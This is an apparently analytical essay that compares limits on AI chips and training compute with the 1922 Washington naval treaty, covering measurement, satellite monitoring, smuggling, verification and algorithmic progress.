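| Method of conversion | Huawei's chips, in GB300s | Both stocks together | Huawei's stock as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip for one chip | 76,000 | 186,000 | 69% |
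| Electrical power | 59,000 | 169,000 | 54% |
| 8-bit operations per second | 15,000 | 125,000 | 13% |

Japan's battle fleet in 1922 was between half and two-thirds the size of the American one in every unit proposed. Here the smaller stock of chips is anywhere from an eighth to more than two-thirds of the larger, depending on the unit, so negotiators would have good reason to fight over which unit to use. A country would want its chips to count for little under a fixed ceiling, but for a lot under a ratio based on existing strength, like the one Hughes proposed.

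Rated speed can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that, by rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power, though rated speed may not match performance in use. Sometimes two chips cannot be compared fairly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives an estimate that Huawei's 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, but the figure depends on 4-bit numbers, which the older H20 cannot process directly.

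Epoch AI points out that running a model often depends less on how fast a chip calculates than on how fast it can read its memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A country held to a fixed 8-bit total could therefore have raised its capacity to run agents by around three-quarters by replacing old chips with new ones.

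A ceiling in megawatts would also let computing capacity grow. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At these rates, the largest sites get roughly 40 per cent more computing out of each megawatt every year.

The draft treaty partly addresses this problem by using more than one measure. It counts a group of chips as large if the group exceeds the limit on either speed or memory, and it counts training operations by whichever method gives the higher total. The naval treaty similarly defined a capital ship by either its tonnage or its guns, so a designer could not avoid the definition by keeping one of them small.

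### What a satellite can see

The largest data centres are at least as conspicuous as a battleship under construction. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 was a site at New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic use, with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene about 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

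Epoch AI used satellite images to follow the Huawei site, much as a naval attaché would have followed a new ship. Workers were clearing the land in October 2023. Analysts could tell that the first building was running by June 2025 because the turning fans on its cooling towers left coloured streaks in the images. A second was running by May 2026, with cars parked outside. By August the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity and 18 per cent of its power.

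These estimates are rough. Epoch expects its power figure for a site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. If the stronger country's total were too low by that factor and the weaker country's too high, a true ratio of 5 to 3 would look like 3.6 to 4.2. Errors at different sites would partly cancel out in a national total, unless they all came from the same mistake about cooling equipment or chips.

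Outside observers don't see everything either. In September 2026 Epoch's survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treated the figures for China as a minimum because little is public about its computing infrastructure. Intelligence services should do better than Epoch because they have their own satellites and informants.

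They would have less time to react than a naval staff had. A battleship took about three years to build. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. Colossus 2, which began beside an existing building, had its first 110,000 chips running less than eight months after land clearing started.

### A narrow supply chain

Inspectors could also count chips where they are made. Scher and colleagues describe how few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and perhaps two or three of its plants can run the process used for most AI chips. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.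 A new supplier would need years to replace any of these companies and would struggle to do so in secret.

The supply chain has widened somewhat since they wrote. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s. China is also developing its own manufacturers, and a foreign inspector could count their output only if China agreed. But a handful of companies still supply most of the world's compute, and their sales records are a good place to start a count. Epoch estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the compute produced since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

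Counting at the factory would miss chips that customers already have. By the end of 2025 the world's stock was around 20 million H100-equivalents. New chips will soon outnumber these, since the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, which does not fall just because the total rises.

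### Smuggled chips

The illegal trade in Nvidia chips is the best available test of how well a government can keep track of them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many arrived anyway, using two methods:

- **Chips that went missing on the way out.** Analysts added up the quantities in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.
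- **Chips on sale in China.** They multiplied the number of dealers by the amount each seemed to sell, and allowed for buyers who avoided dealers. This gave 700,000.

The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of the compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Two earlier studies overlap with it. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

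Two of the documented cases account for more than four-fifths of the chips. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, or about 80,000 chips. Journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported some 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could later find in Megaspeed's data centres. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

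For a treaty, the uncertainty about China's compute matters more than the central estimate. Epoch's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips bring the national total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, depending on which estimate of smuggling is used. The highest total is nearly twice the lowest, and the Admiralty was never that unsure how many battleships Japan had.

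In one respect, this is a harsher test than a treaty would face. The smugglers broke American law, but selling the chips inside China was legal, and Chinese police had no reason to look for them. A Chinese government that had signed a limit would have promised to help enforce it. But if that government secretly wanted the chips, it could use the dealers and shell companies that already exist.

### Rented chips

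A company can also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. Epoch left such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed them. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Republican congressman Michael Lawler had complained that controls on physical exports let China use American technology "through the cloud".

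A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

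The threshold equals about 758 H100s or 300 of the newer GB300s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large customer among its own linked sites. But a customer could rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected companies. Renting this way is easier to detect because the rule also requires data centres overseas to identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

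Chips are harder to assign to a country than battleships were, because they can be rented. A battleship belonged to the navy whose flag it flew, but a chip in Malaysia may belong to a Singaporean company and be used only by a Chinese one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use, and even Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as its owner. National totals would therefore depend on whether the treaty counted chips by location, owner or user. The draft treaty uses location, because a government can send inspectors only to buildings on its own territory.

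### How much could a hidden site hold?

Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000. They are unsure whether sites of 1,000 could be found, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The next table gives estimates for sites of these sizes, assuming they used GB300s at the same power per chip as Colossus 2. The table also assumes that China's total was 2 million H100-equivalents, because Epoch says the 660,000 smuggled ones were about a third of it. The last column shows how long each site would take, at half its rated speed, to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty would allow for training one model.

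| Size in H100-equivalents | GB300 chips | Power | Share of China's stock | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.9 MW | 0.05% | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 9 MW | 0.5% | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 90 MW | 5% | 3 hours |

A secret site of 10,000 chips would hardly change the balance between two countries. One 35,000-ton battleship was a ninth of Japan's tonnage ceiling, and China would need 22 such sites to hide a ninth of its compute. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of being discovered each month, the chance that all 22 would still be secret after a year would be about 7 per cent (0.99 to the power of 264). But finding one site would not reveal the other 21, whereas an attaché who found a secret battleship would have found the whole hidden ninth.

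The same site looks much more dangerous under a treaty that limits what anyone may train. It could exceed the limit in little more than a day and complete a training run a hundred times larger in about four months. One small site would therefore be enough to defeat a ban on large training runs, whereas a cap on each country's total compute could tolerate some hidden chips, as the naval treaty tolerated somewhat overweight cruisers.

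### The rules in the 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues chose the ban. It would apply to everyone, with the United States and China leading a coalition to enforce it.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it |
| Less than 10²² | Free |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

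The draft's upper limit is below what some developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft sets the limit low partly because better methods get more out of the same compute, which is also why it would restrict research.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s running at half speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A group small enough to escape the rule could therefore train a small model but would take impractically long to reach the banned level. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would catch few private owners by accident. Only seven of the newer GB300s would be enough to exceed the 16-H100 threshold.

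The draft acknowledges that groups this small would be hard to find. Its drafters hope that sales records, legal reporting requirements and tip-offs would reveal most chips, and that the few still missing would be too scattered to matter. This is plausible if the government is honestly looking for the chips, but much less so if it is hiding them. For that case, the draft relies on foreign intelligence and surprise inspections.

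### How the checks would work

1. **Register the chips.** Each government lists the type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers of its chips, and how they connect to one another. It updates the list every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip stays on the list until inspectors certify that someone has destroyed it.
2. **Declare the sites.** Owners keep their chips, but only in buildings that inspectors can visit. Governments may have to merge small sites if there are too many to watch.
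3. **Follow new chips from the factory.** Monitors count processors and memory as they leave the plant and track them until a declared site installs them. A plant that nobody can monitor has to stop making AI chips.
4. **Inspect.** Inspectors compare the chips in the building with the register. They can also demand to see a place that nobody has declared.
5. **Measure power, heat and network traffic.** With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one. If inspectors allow only slow cables between them, the chips can answer users' questions but cannot easily train a large model.
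6. **Check the work.** The operator declares what its chips have been doing. Inspectors run some of the declared work again and see whether they get the same result.
7. **Use the chips themselves.** Security features in the hardware record what a chip does, or let the coalition switch it off remotely.

A naval treaty could stop at the equivalent of the first step, because a battleship had no use except as a warship. The same AI chip can run a hospital's software or train a banned model, and it looks the same from outside in both cases. Power readings help a little, but a site running permitted tasks at high load may use about as much electricity as one that is breaking the rules. The last three steps are attempts to find out what the chips are doing.

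### Which checks exist

Governments can already find large sites and question the companies that sell chips. Cameras, seals and visiting inspectors are also proven tools. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses them to monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues quote a count of over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place.

A chip register needs political agreement more than new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one that would update a chip's recorded owner and location with every sale. Tang reports that in November 2026 some American senators wanted the Commerce Department to start tracking AI chips. That would be a national system, however, and a rival would want to check it.

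Checking how chips are used is at a much earlier stage. Slow cables prevent training only as long as it needs more data traffic than running a model does, and researchers may find ways around that. For this reason, the draft would restrict research into training across scattered sites. Re-running declared work reveals false declarations, but not work on chips that the operator never declared.

On-chip mechanisms have the most potential for verifying limits on AI compute, but they are also the least ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, sets out six layers of verification and rates security features inside the chip as the layer that would show most about how a chip is used. For example, a chip could record its activity for confidential analysis. But existing chips may not be secure enough, and their owners might have to replace them. *Mechanisms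 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests modifying chips after manufacture, through new firmware and operating licences, so that they can run models but not train them.

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that features able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they saw no significant progress in the following year. Fitting these features to existing chips might take another one to two years, provided that inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, under the draft, inspectors would stay at every declared site, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors could easily check that chips were off, but leaving them idle would be expensive for data centres.

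Inspectors would also see much more than a naval attaché did from a quay. For a medium-sized training run, they could examine all the code and data. But access that reassures a rival also exposes secrets, and the same problem kept inspectors out of British dockyards between the wars. The draft therefore allows lighter inspection at military and intelligence data centres, where each government would probably most suspect the other of cheating.

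## Would equal or fixed shares of compute reassure rivals?

Even if inspectors overcame these difficulties and gave the American and Chinese governments an accurate count of each other's chips, each government would still have to guess how well its rival used them, and for what. In 1922 a naval staff could learn most of what it wanted to know by counting battleships, because a battleship had only one use and its fighting power changed slowly.

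### What a lead in methods is worth

Developers get more out of the same chips every year. They find better training methods and better data, so they need less compute to reach a given level of capability. This is algorithmic efficiency, and researchers multiply it by the amount of compute to get what they call effective compute. By this measure, a country with 3 units of compute equals a country with 5 if its methods are 5/3, or 1.67, times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the country with fewer chips has to be ahead in methods by

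ln(5/3) ÷ ln *g* years

If efficiency triples each year, a head start of 0.511 ÷ 1.099, or 0.46 years (less than six months), would make up for having only 60 per cent as many chips.

Nobody knows precisely how fast AI algorithms become more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks what companies charge to run models and estimates about threefold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between 2 and 50. Ho tries to include improvements made after a model's initial training, which other estimates mostly miss, but calls the evidence shoddy.

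Higher figures exist, but they measure slightly different things. Epoch AI reports that the price of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is about developers catching up to a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier because they can train a model on the output of an existing one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it was trained on, using 3 per cent of the training compute.

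The table shows what lead in methods would offset each of two ratios of compute. The 7 to 1 ratio is roughly the present one between the United States and China, according to Epoch's estimate from customs records.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain | Lead that offsets 5 to 3 | Lead that offsets 7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 6.7 months | 25 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 5.6 months | 21 months |
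| Ho | 10-fold | 2.7 months | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, falling prices | 13-fold | 2.4 months | 9 months |
| MIRI, catching up | 60-fold | 1.5 months | 6 months |

Tadepalli's figure is probably the best supported, since it draws on several kinds of evidence, but its own range works out to between 3 and 15 months for a 5:3 ratio.

In 1921 the Japanese navy split over whether Japan should have six or seven battleships for every ten American ones. At Tadepalli's rate, two months of progress in training methods would make up for a proportionally equal gap in compute. An attaché could see a seventh battleship, but a company can keep a better training method secret until it releases a model, and sometimes longer.

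Equal shares would be less reassuring than unequal ones in this respect. A country with a 7:1 advantage in compute could be fairly sure of staying ahead even if its rival had better researchers. If both had equal compute, a lead of a few weeks in methods would decide which country was stronger, and neither could be sure which of them had that lead.

Recent experience also suggests that a country's compute is only a rough guide to the quality of its models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Both gaps are surprisingly small for a country with about a seventh of America's compute. But national totals include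 chips that serve customers, so the largest Chinese training runs may have been more than a seventh the size of the largest American ones. Comparisons of model performance also leave out how many copies of a model each country can run at once, which depends directly on its chips.

### What a ceiling would still hold back

Defenders of compute limits can reply that compute still matters even as methods improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Because efficiency has also grown 2.5-fold a year, effective compute has grown about 12.5-fold a year. A ceiling on the size of training runs would remove the fivefold growth in compute.

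| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a thousandfold rise in effective compute, without a ceiling | With a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 3 years |

A ceiling would therefore delay a thousandfold rise by almost five years on the slower estimate and by a little over one year on the faster one. Even the shorter delay could help governments that need time to work out safety rules or a broader settlement.

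Methods might also improve more slowly under a ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older design it replaced. In small experiments of 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations it was 26 times as efficient, and extending the trend to 10²³ gives a factor of over 20,000. Much of the apparent progress from new inventions may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as training runs get larger. Tadepalli calculates from the same work that gains independent of scale were only about 9 per cent a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a country would need a lead of nearly six years in methods to offset a 5:3 disadvantage in compute, and shares of compute would be almost as informative as shares of battleship tonnage.

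That is the most favourable case for a compute treaty, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figures for modern training runs are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for much of the recent progress.

Equal or fixed shares of compute would reassure rivals least if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up without any new chips. Tadepalli calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion. It requires that each doubling of research effort at least double efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency has been growing by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, which is barely over the threshold of 1. A second condition concerns how quickly AI learns to do the research tasks that still need people. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of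 Tadepalli's simulations, although Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability.

If it happened, a country could keep to its share of chips and still get far ahead of its rivals, so a fixed share would not reassure them. But the model assumes that researchers have all the compute they need for experiments, and under a tight limit they might not.

### The same chips for business, science and war

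Even if both countries had identical methods, a count of chips would cover mostly civilian activity. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how civilian uses affect arms control. They argue that almost every military technology has some civilian use and that two other properties decide whether governments can limit it:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. It depends on appearance, on how manufacturers make each version, on where users keep it, and on how quickly they can convert one into the other.
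- **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector will learn about things the treaty does not cover.

Vaynman and Volpe then compare 24 technologies, some of them at more than one period.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships: agreements that each side checked with its own intelligence |
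| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

The position of missiles in this table changed between 1964 and the early 1970s. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the missiles sat in underground silos while the space rockets were larger and stood on well-known pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

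A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, and could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Inspecting spacecraft would have settled the matter but exposed other military secrets. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

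Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be as hard to limit as anti-satellite weapons. Inspectors may be unable to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without reading its code, and governments will be reluctant to reveal it because so many of their other systems will depend on AI. They conclude that controls face "insurmountable challenges".

That conclusion is a little too strong for compute. The comparison covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately excludes components such as microprocessors. Only five technologies fall in the worst group, and governments still agreed to ban one of them, biological weapons, though the ban is poorly verified. The largest AI data centres are also few and physically separate, rather like nuclear plants, so governments might accept inspectors there even if they wouldn't accept them across the whole economy.

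The conversion of civilian chips to military use is harder to avoid. In an invented example, two countries have 5 million and 3 million identical chips, and each uses a tenth of them for military work. They then have 500,000 and 300,000 military chips, the treaty's 5:3 ratio. If the second country moves half its chips to military work, it has 1.5 million to the first country's 500,000, three times as many, without exceeding its ceiling or buying any chips. An operator can make this change by loading different software.

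The first country could respond just as quickly once it noticed. It would need to convert 30 per cent of its chips to match the second country and half of them to restore the old ratio. But it would have to take those chips from companies and hospitals that were using them, and the second country might need only a few months to finish whatever it had started. Conversion is so easy, as it was with the aircraft that Hughes left out of his plan, that a country's share of compute is a better guide to what it could do in an emergency than to what it is doing now.

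### How long a count would stay accurate

A battleship stayed on the naval treaty's list for twenty years, so most of the 1923 list was still useful to a staff officer in 1930.

Chips age much faster than battleships. In 2025 the large cloud companies generally assumed in their accounts that a server would last five or six years. The typical chip is younger still because the stock is growing. If the total stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as the output of new chips has, 60 per cent of it is less than a year old at any time and 84 per cent is less than two. A ceiling would slow this growth, but owners would still want to replace their chips every few years, and with each new generation rivals would argue again about how many old chips one new chip is worth.

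Short construction times also make it easier to break out, that is, to leave or cheat on the limit and gain an advantage before others respond. A country with 3 units of compute that resumed growing 2.5-fold a year would pass a rival still at 5 in under seven months. After giving notice that it would leave the naval treaty, Japan took seven years to put its first larger battleship into service. A compute treaty could also require two years' notice, but a government could spend those years putting up power lines and empty buildings, which have innocent uses, and fill the buildings with chips as soon as the limit ended.

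The rival could prepare in the same way and also build quickly. Fast construction is less dangerous when both sides know that neither can keep a lead for long. But each would then have good reason to stay ready to race, and those preparations would look alarming from outside.

### Private owners and the price of giving up chips

Governments owned the battleships of 1921 and could scrap them on their own authority, whereas most AI compute belongs to companies and earns them money. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the developer Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. By comparison, the United States wrote off $330 million on its unfinished battleships, or about $6 billion at today's prices.

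Limits on compute would also face more political resistance than limits on battleships did. Taxpayers paid for battleships and got no financial return, so Congress and the Diet were glad of a treaty that let them stop. With AI, shareholders pay for most of the chips and expect a return, and the companies' customers would notice if the chips were shut off. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up both useful AI capabilities and the American lead. If the American government destroyed private chips instead of restricting them, it would probably also have to compensate their owners.

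Giving up chips is expensive, but the civilian part of the cost does little to signal peaceful intent, because peaceful and expansionist governments lose the same civilian income. In the earlier battleship example, the peaceful government gained 2 from the deal and the expansionist one lost 4. If each also loses 3 in business, the results become −1 and −7. Both governments then refuse the deal, so their rivals can't tell from the refusal which one is peaceful.

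Negotiators could reduce this problem by limiting only the activities that rivals fear, such as very large training runs, and leaving ordinary commercial use alone. Such limits would do less civilian harm, and rivals could learn more from a state's acceptance of them, but inspectors would then have to determine what the chips were being used for.

### Substitutes for the fortification freeze and the pact

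At Washington, Japan accepted a limit of 60 per cent of American battleship tonnage because the United States also agreed to a freeze on its bases, which kept the stronger American fleet at a distance. Distance would not protect a country from a rival's AI in this way, because an attacker can use a model over a network from anywhere.

The nearest physical equivalent to Article XIX's freeze on naval bases would perhaps be a freeze on new factories for advanced chips. Like a naval base, a chip factory stays in one place and takes years to build. A freeze would lengthen the time a country needed to break out of an agreement, though it would not reduce either country's compute. China would give up the most, because it is behind in making AI hardware and a freeze would keep it behind. The United States gave up the most under Article XIX and got its preferred ratio in return, so a Chinese government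 might reasonably ask for a larger share of compute than it now has. Both countries would also still depend on factories in Taiwan, the place they are most likely to fight over.

Scher and colleagues propose a different kind of safeguard, a ban on research that would make AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, which would directly address the lead in methods. Their suggested enforcement measures include interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. These might work reasonably well where employees can speak freely. A rival would trust them much less where a government wanted the research to continue and could punish anyone who reported it.

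Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour when governments cannot limit a technology. Two governments might agree, for example, to keep AI out of certain decisions about nuclear weapons, or not to use it to attack each other's power grids. Outsiders could see the effects of some violations without inspecting code. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the other side could respond only after the damage is done. A rule about behaviour would not give the warning before an attack that made the fortification freeze reassuring to Japan.

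After the Four-Power Treaty, American planners no longer had to add the British and Japanese fleets together. Chinese planners similarly have to consider the compute of countries that might side with the United States. By Epoch's estimate, 18 per cent of the compute produced since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. If all of those countries sided with the United States, the ratio against China would be 9 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. A ratio between the two largest powers would therefore do little to reassure China without some understanding about allies' chips and renting them out.

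### One ceiling for everyone, or a share for each country

The best-known proposals for compute limits do not use national shares. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations everywhere, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft from outside government, also sets a single global ceiling. Both are meant mainly to prevent a very capable AI system from escaping human control, whichever country built it. No one at the Washington conference had a similar fear about battleships. A common ceiling addresses the danger of losing control better than a ratio, because a country with three-fifths of its rival's compute could still build a dangerous system.

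A common ceiling on compute could also reassure rivals, as long as each believed the other was obeying it. But AI methods would keep improving, so governments would have to lower the ceiling regularly to hold capability steady. If efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year, a ceiling that began at 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² after five years. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the ceiling would have to fall that far in two. Scher and colleagues would let a small council led by the United States and China change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, so that changes can be made quickly. The naval treaty provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years. Over that time, efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year would rise about 1,500-fold.

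Frequent revisions would reopen the bargain each time, and a government whose methods had fallen behind would have a reason to resist a lower ceiling. The naval powers had trouble renewing their limits even twice in fifteen years.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre survey older arms treaties, including the naval agreements of 1922, 1930 and 1936, to judge whether limits on AI are feasible. They point out that the treaties of that era limited particular weapons, not the science behind them. They compare AI to electricity and say banning all AI would be like countries agreeing in the nineteenth century not to industrialise. They still think governments could restrict some military uses of AI, and they list control of computing hardware among the ways to check compliance.

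Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control works best for weapons of limited military value. The naval treaty is an exception, since all three navies considered the battleship the core of a fleet. They could limit battleships because a ratio left each of them with a battle fleet. Governments might therefore limit AI despite its military value, though that value makes a ban less likely than a shared ceiling that leaves everyone with something useful.

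NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the approach altogether. It calls treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap a "category error", because it sees AI as a general-purpose capability and the real contest as one over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, skilled people and energy. It also suspects that China would use an agreement to slow the United States down and catch up. The second objection is more serious for reassurance. Inputs can in principle be limited, and compute is one of those NIPP lists. But if American officials believed that China would sign any agreement only to catch up, they would not take its signature as evidence of peaceful intentions. Some American officers said much the same about Japan in 1922.

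An article in War on the Rocks takes a position between these, calling the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Past treaties can help negotiators work out what inspectors must see and what secrets they would learn in the process. But they cannot create a shared wish to stop, which the American, British and Japanese governments all had in 1921.

Governments showed little sign in 2026 that equal or fixed shares of compute would reassure them. The most prominent international statement on AI safety that autumn, the Paris Call of 9 November, sets no limit on compute, on the size of training runs or on any country's share of chips (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Nine governments signed it, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised to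 be able to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also agreed to share information about serious incidents. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

The Paris Call's system of alerts resembles the promise in the Four-Power Treaty of 1921 to communicate "fully and frankly", and a warning that an AI system had escaped control would be useful to any government. But the Call falls short as a substitute for the treaty because neither the United States nor China signed it, whereas the treaty included all three of the rivals whose fleets were at issue.

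In 2026, no government appears to have proposed a numerical ceiling on its own compute. The American licensing rule of November contains a number, but it restricts a rival's compute and does not limit the American total.
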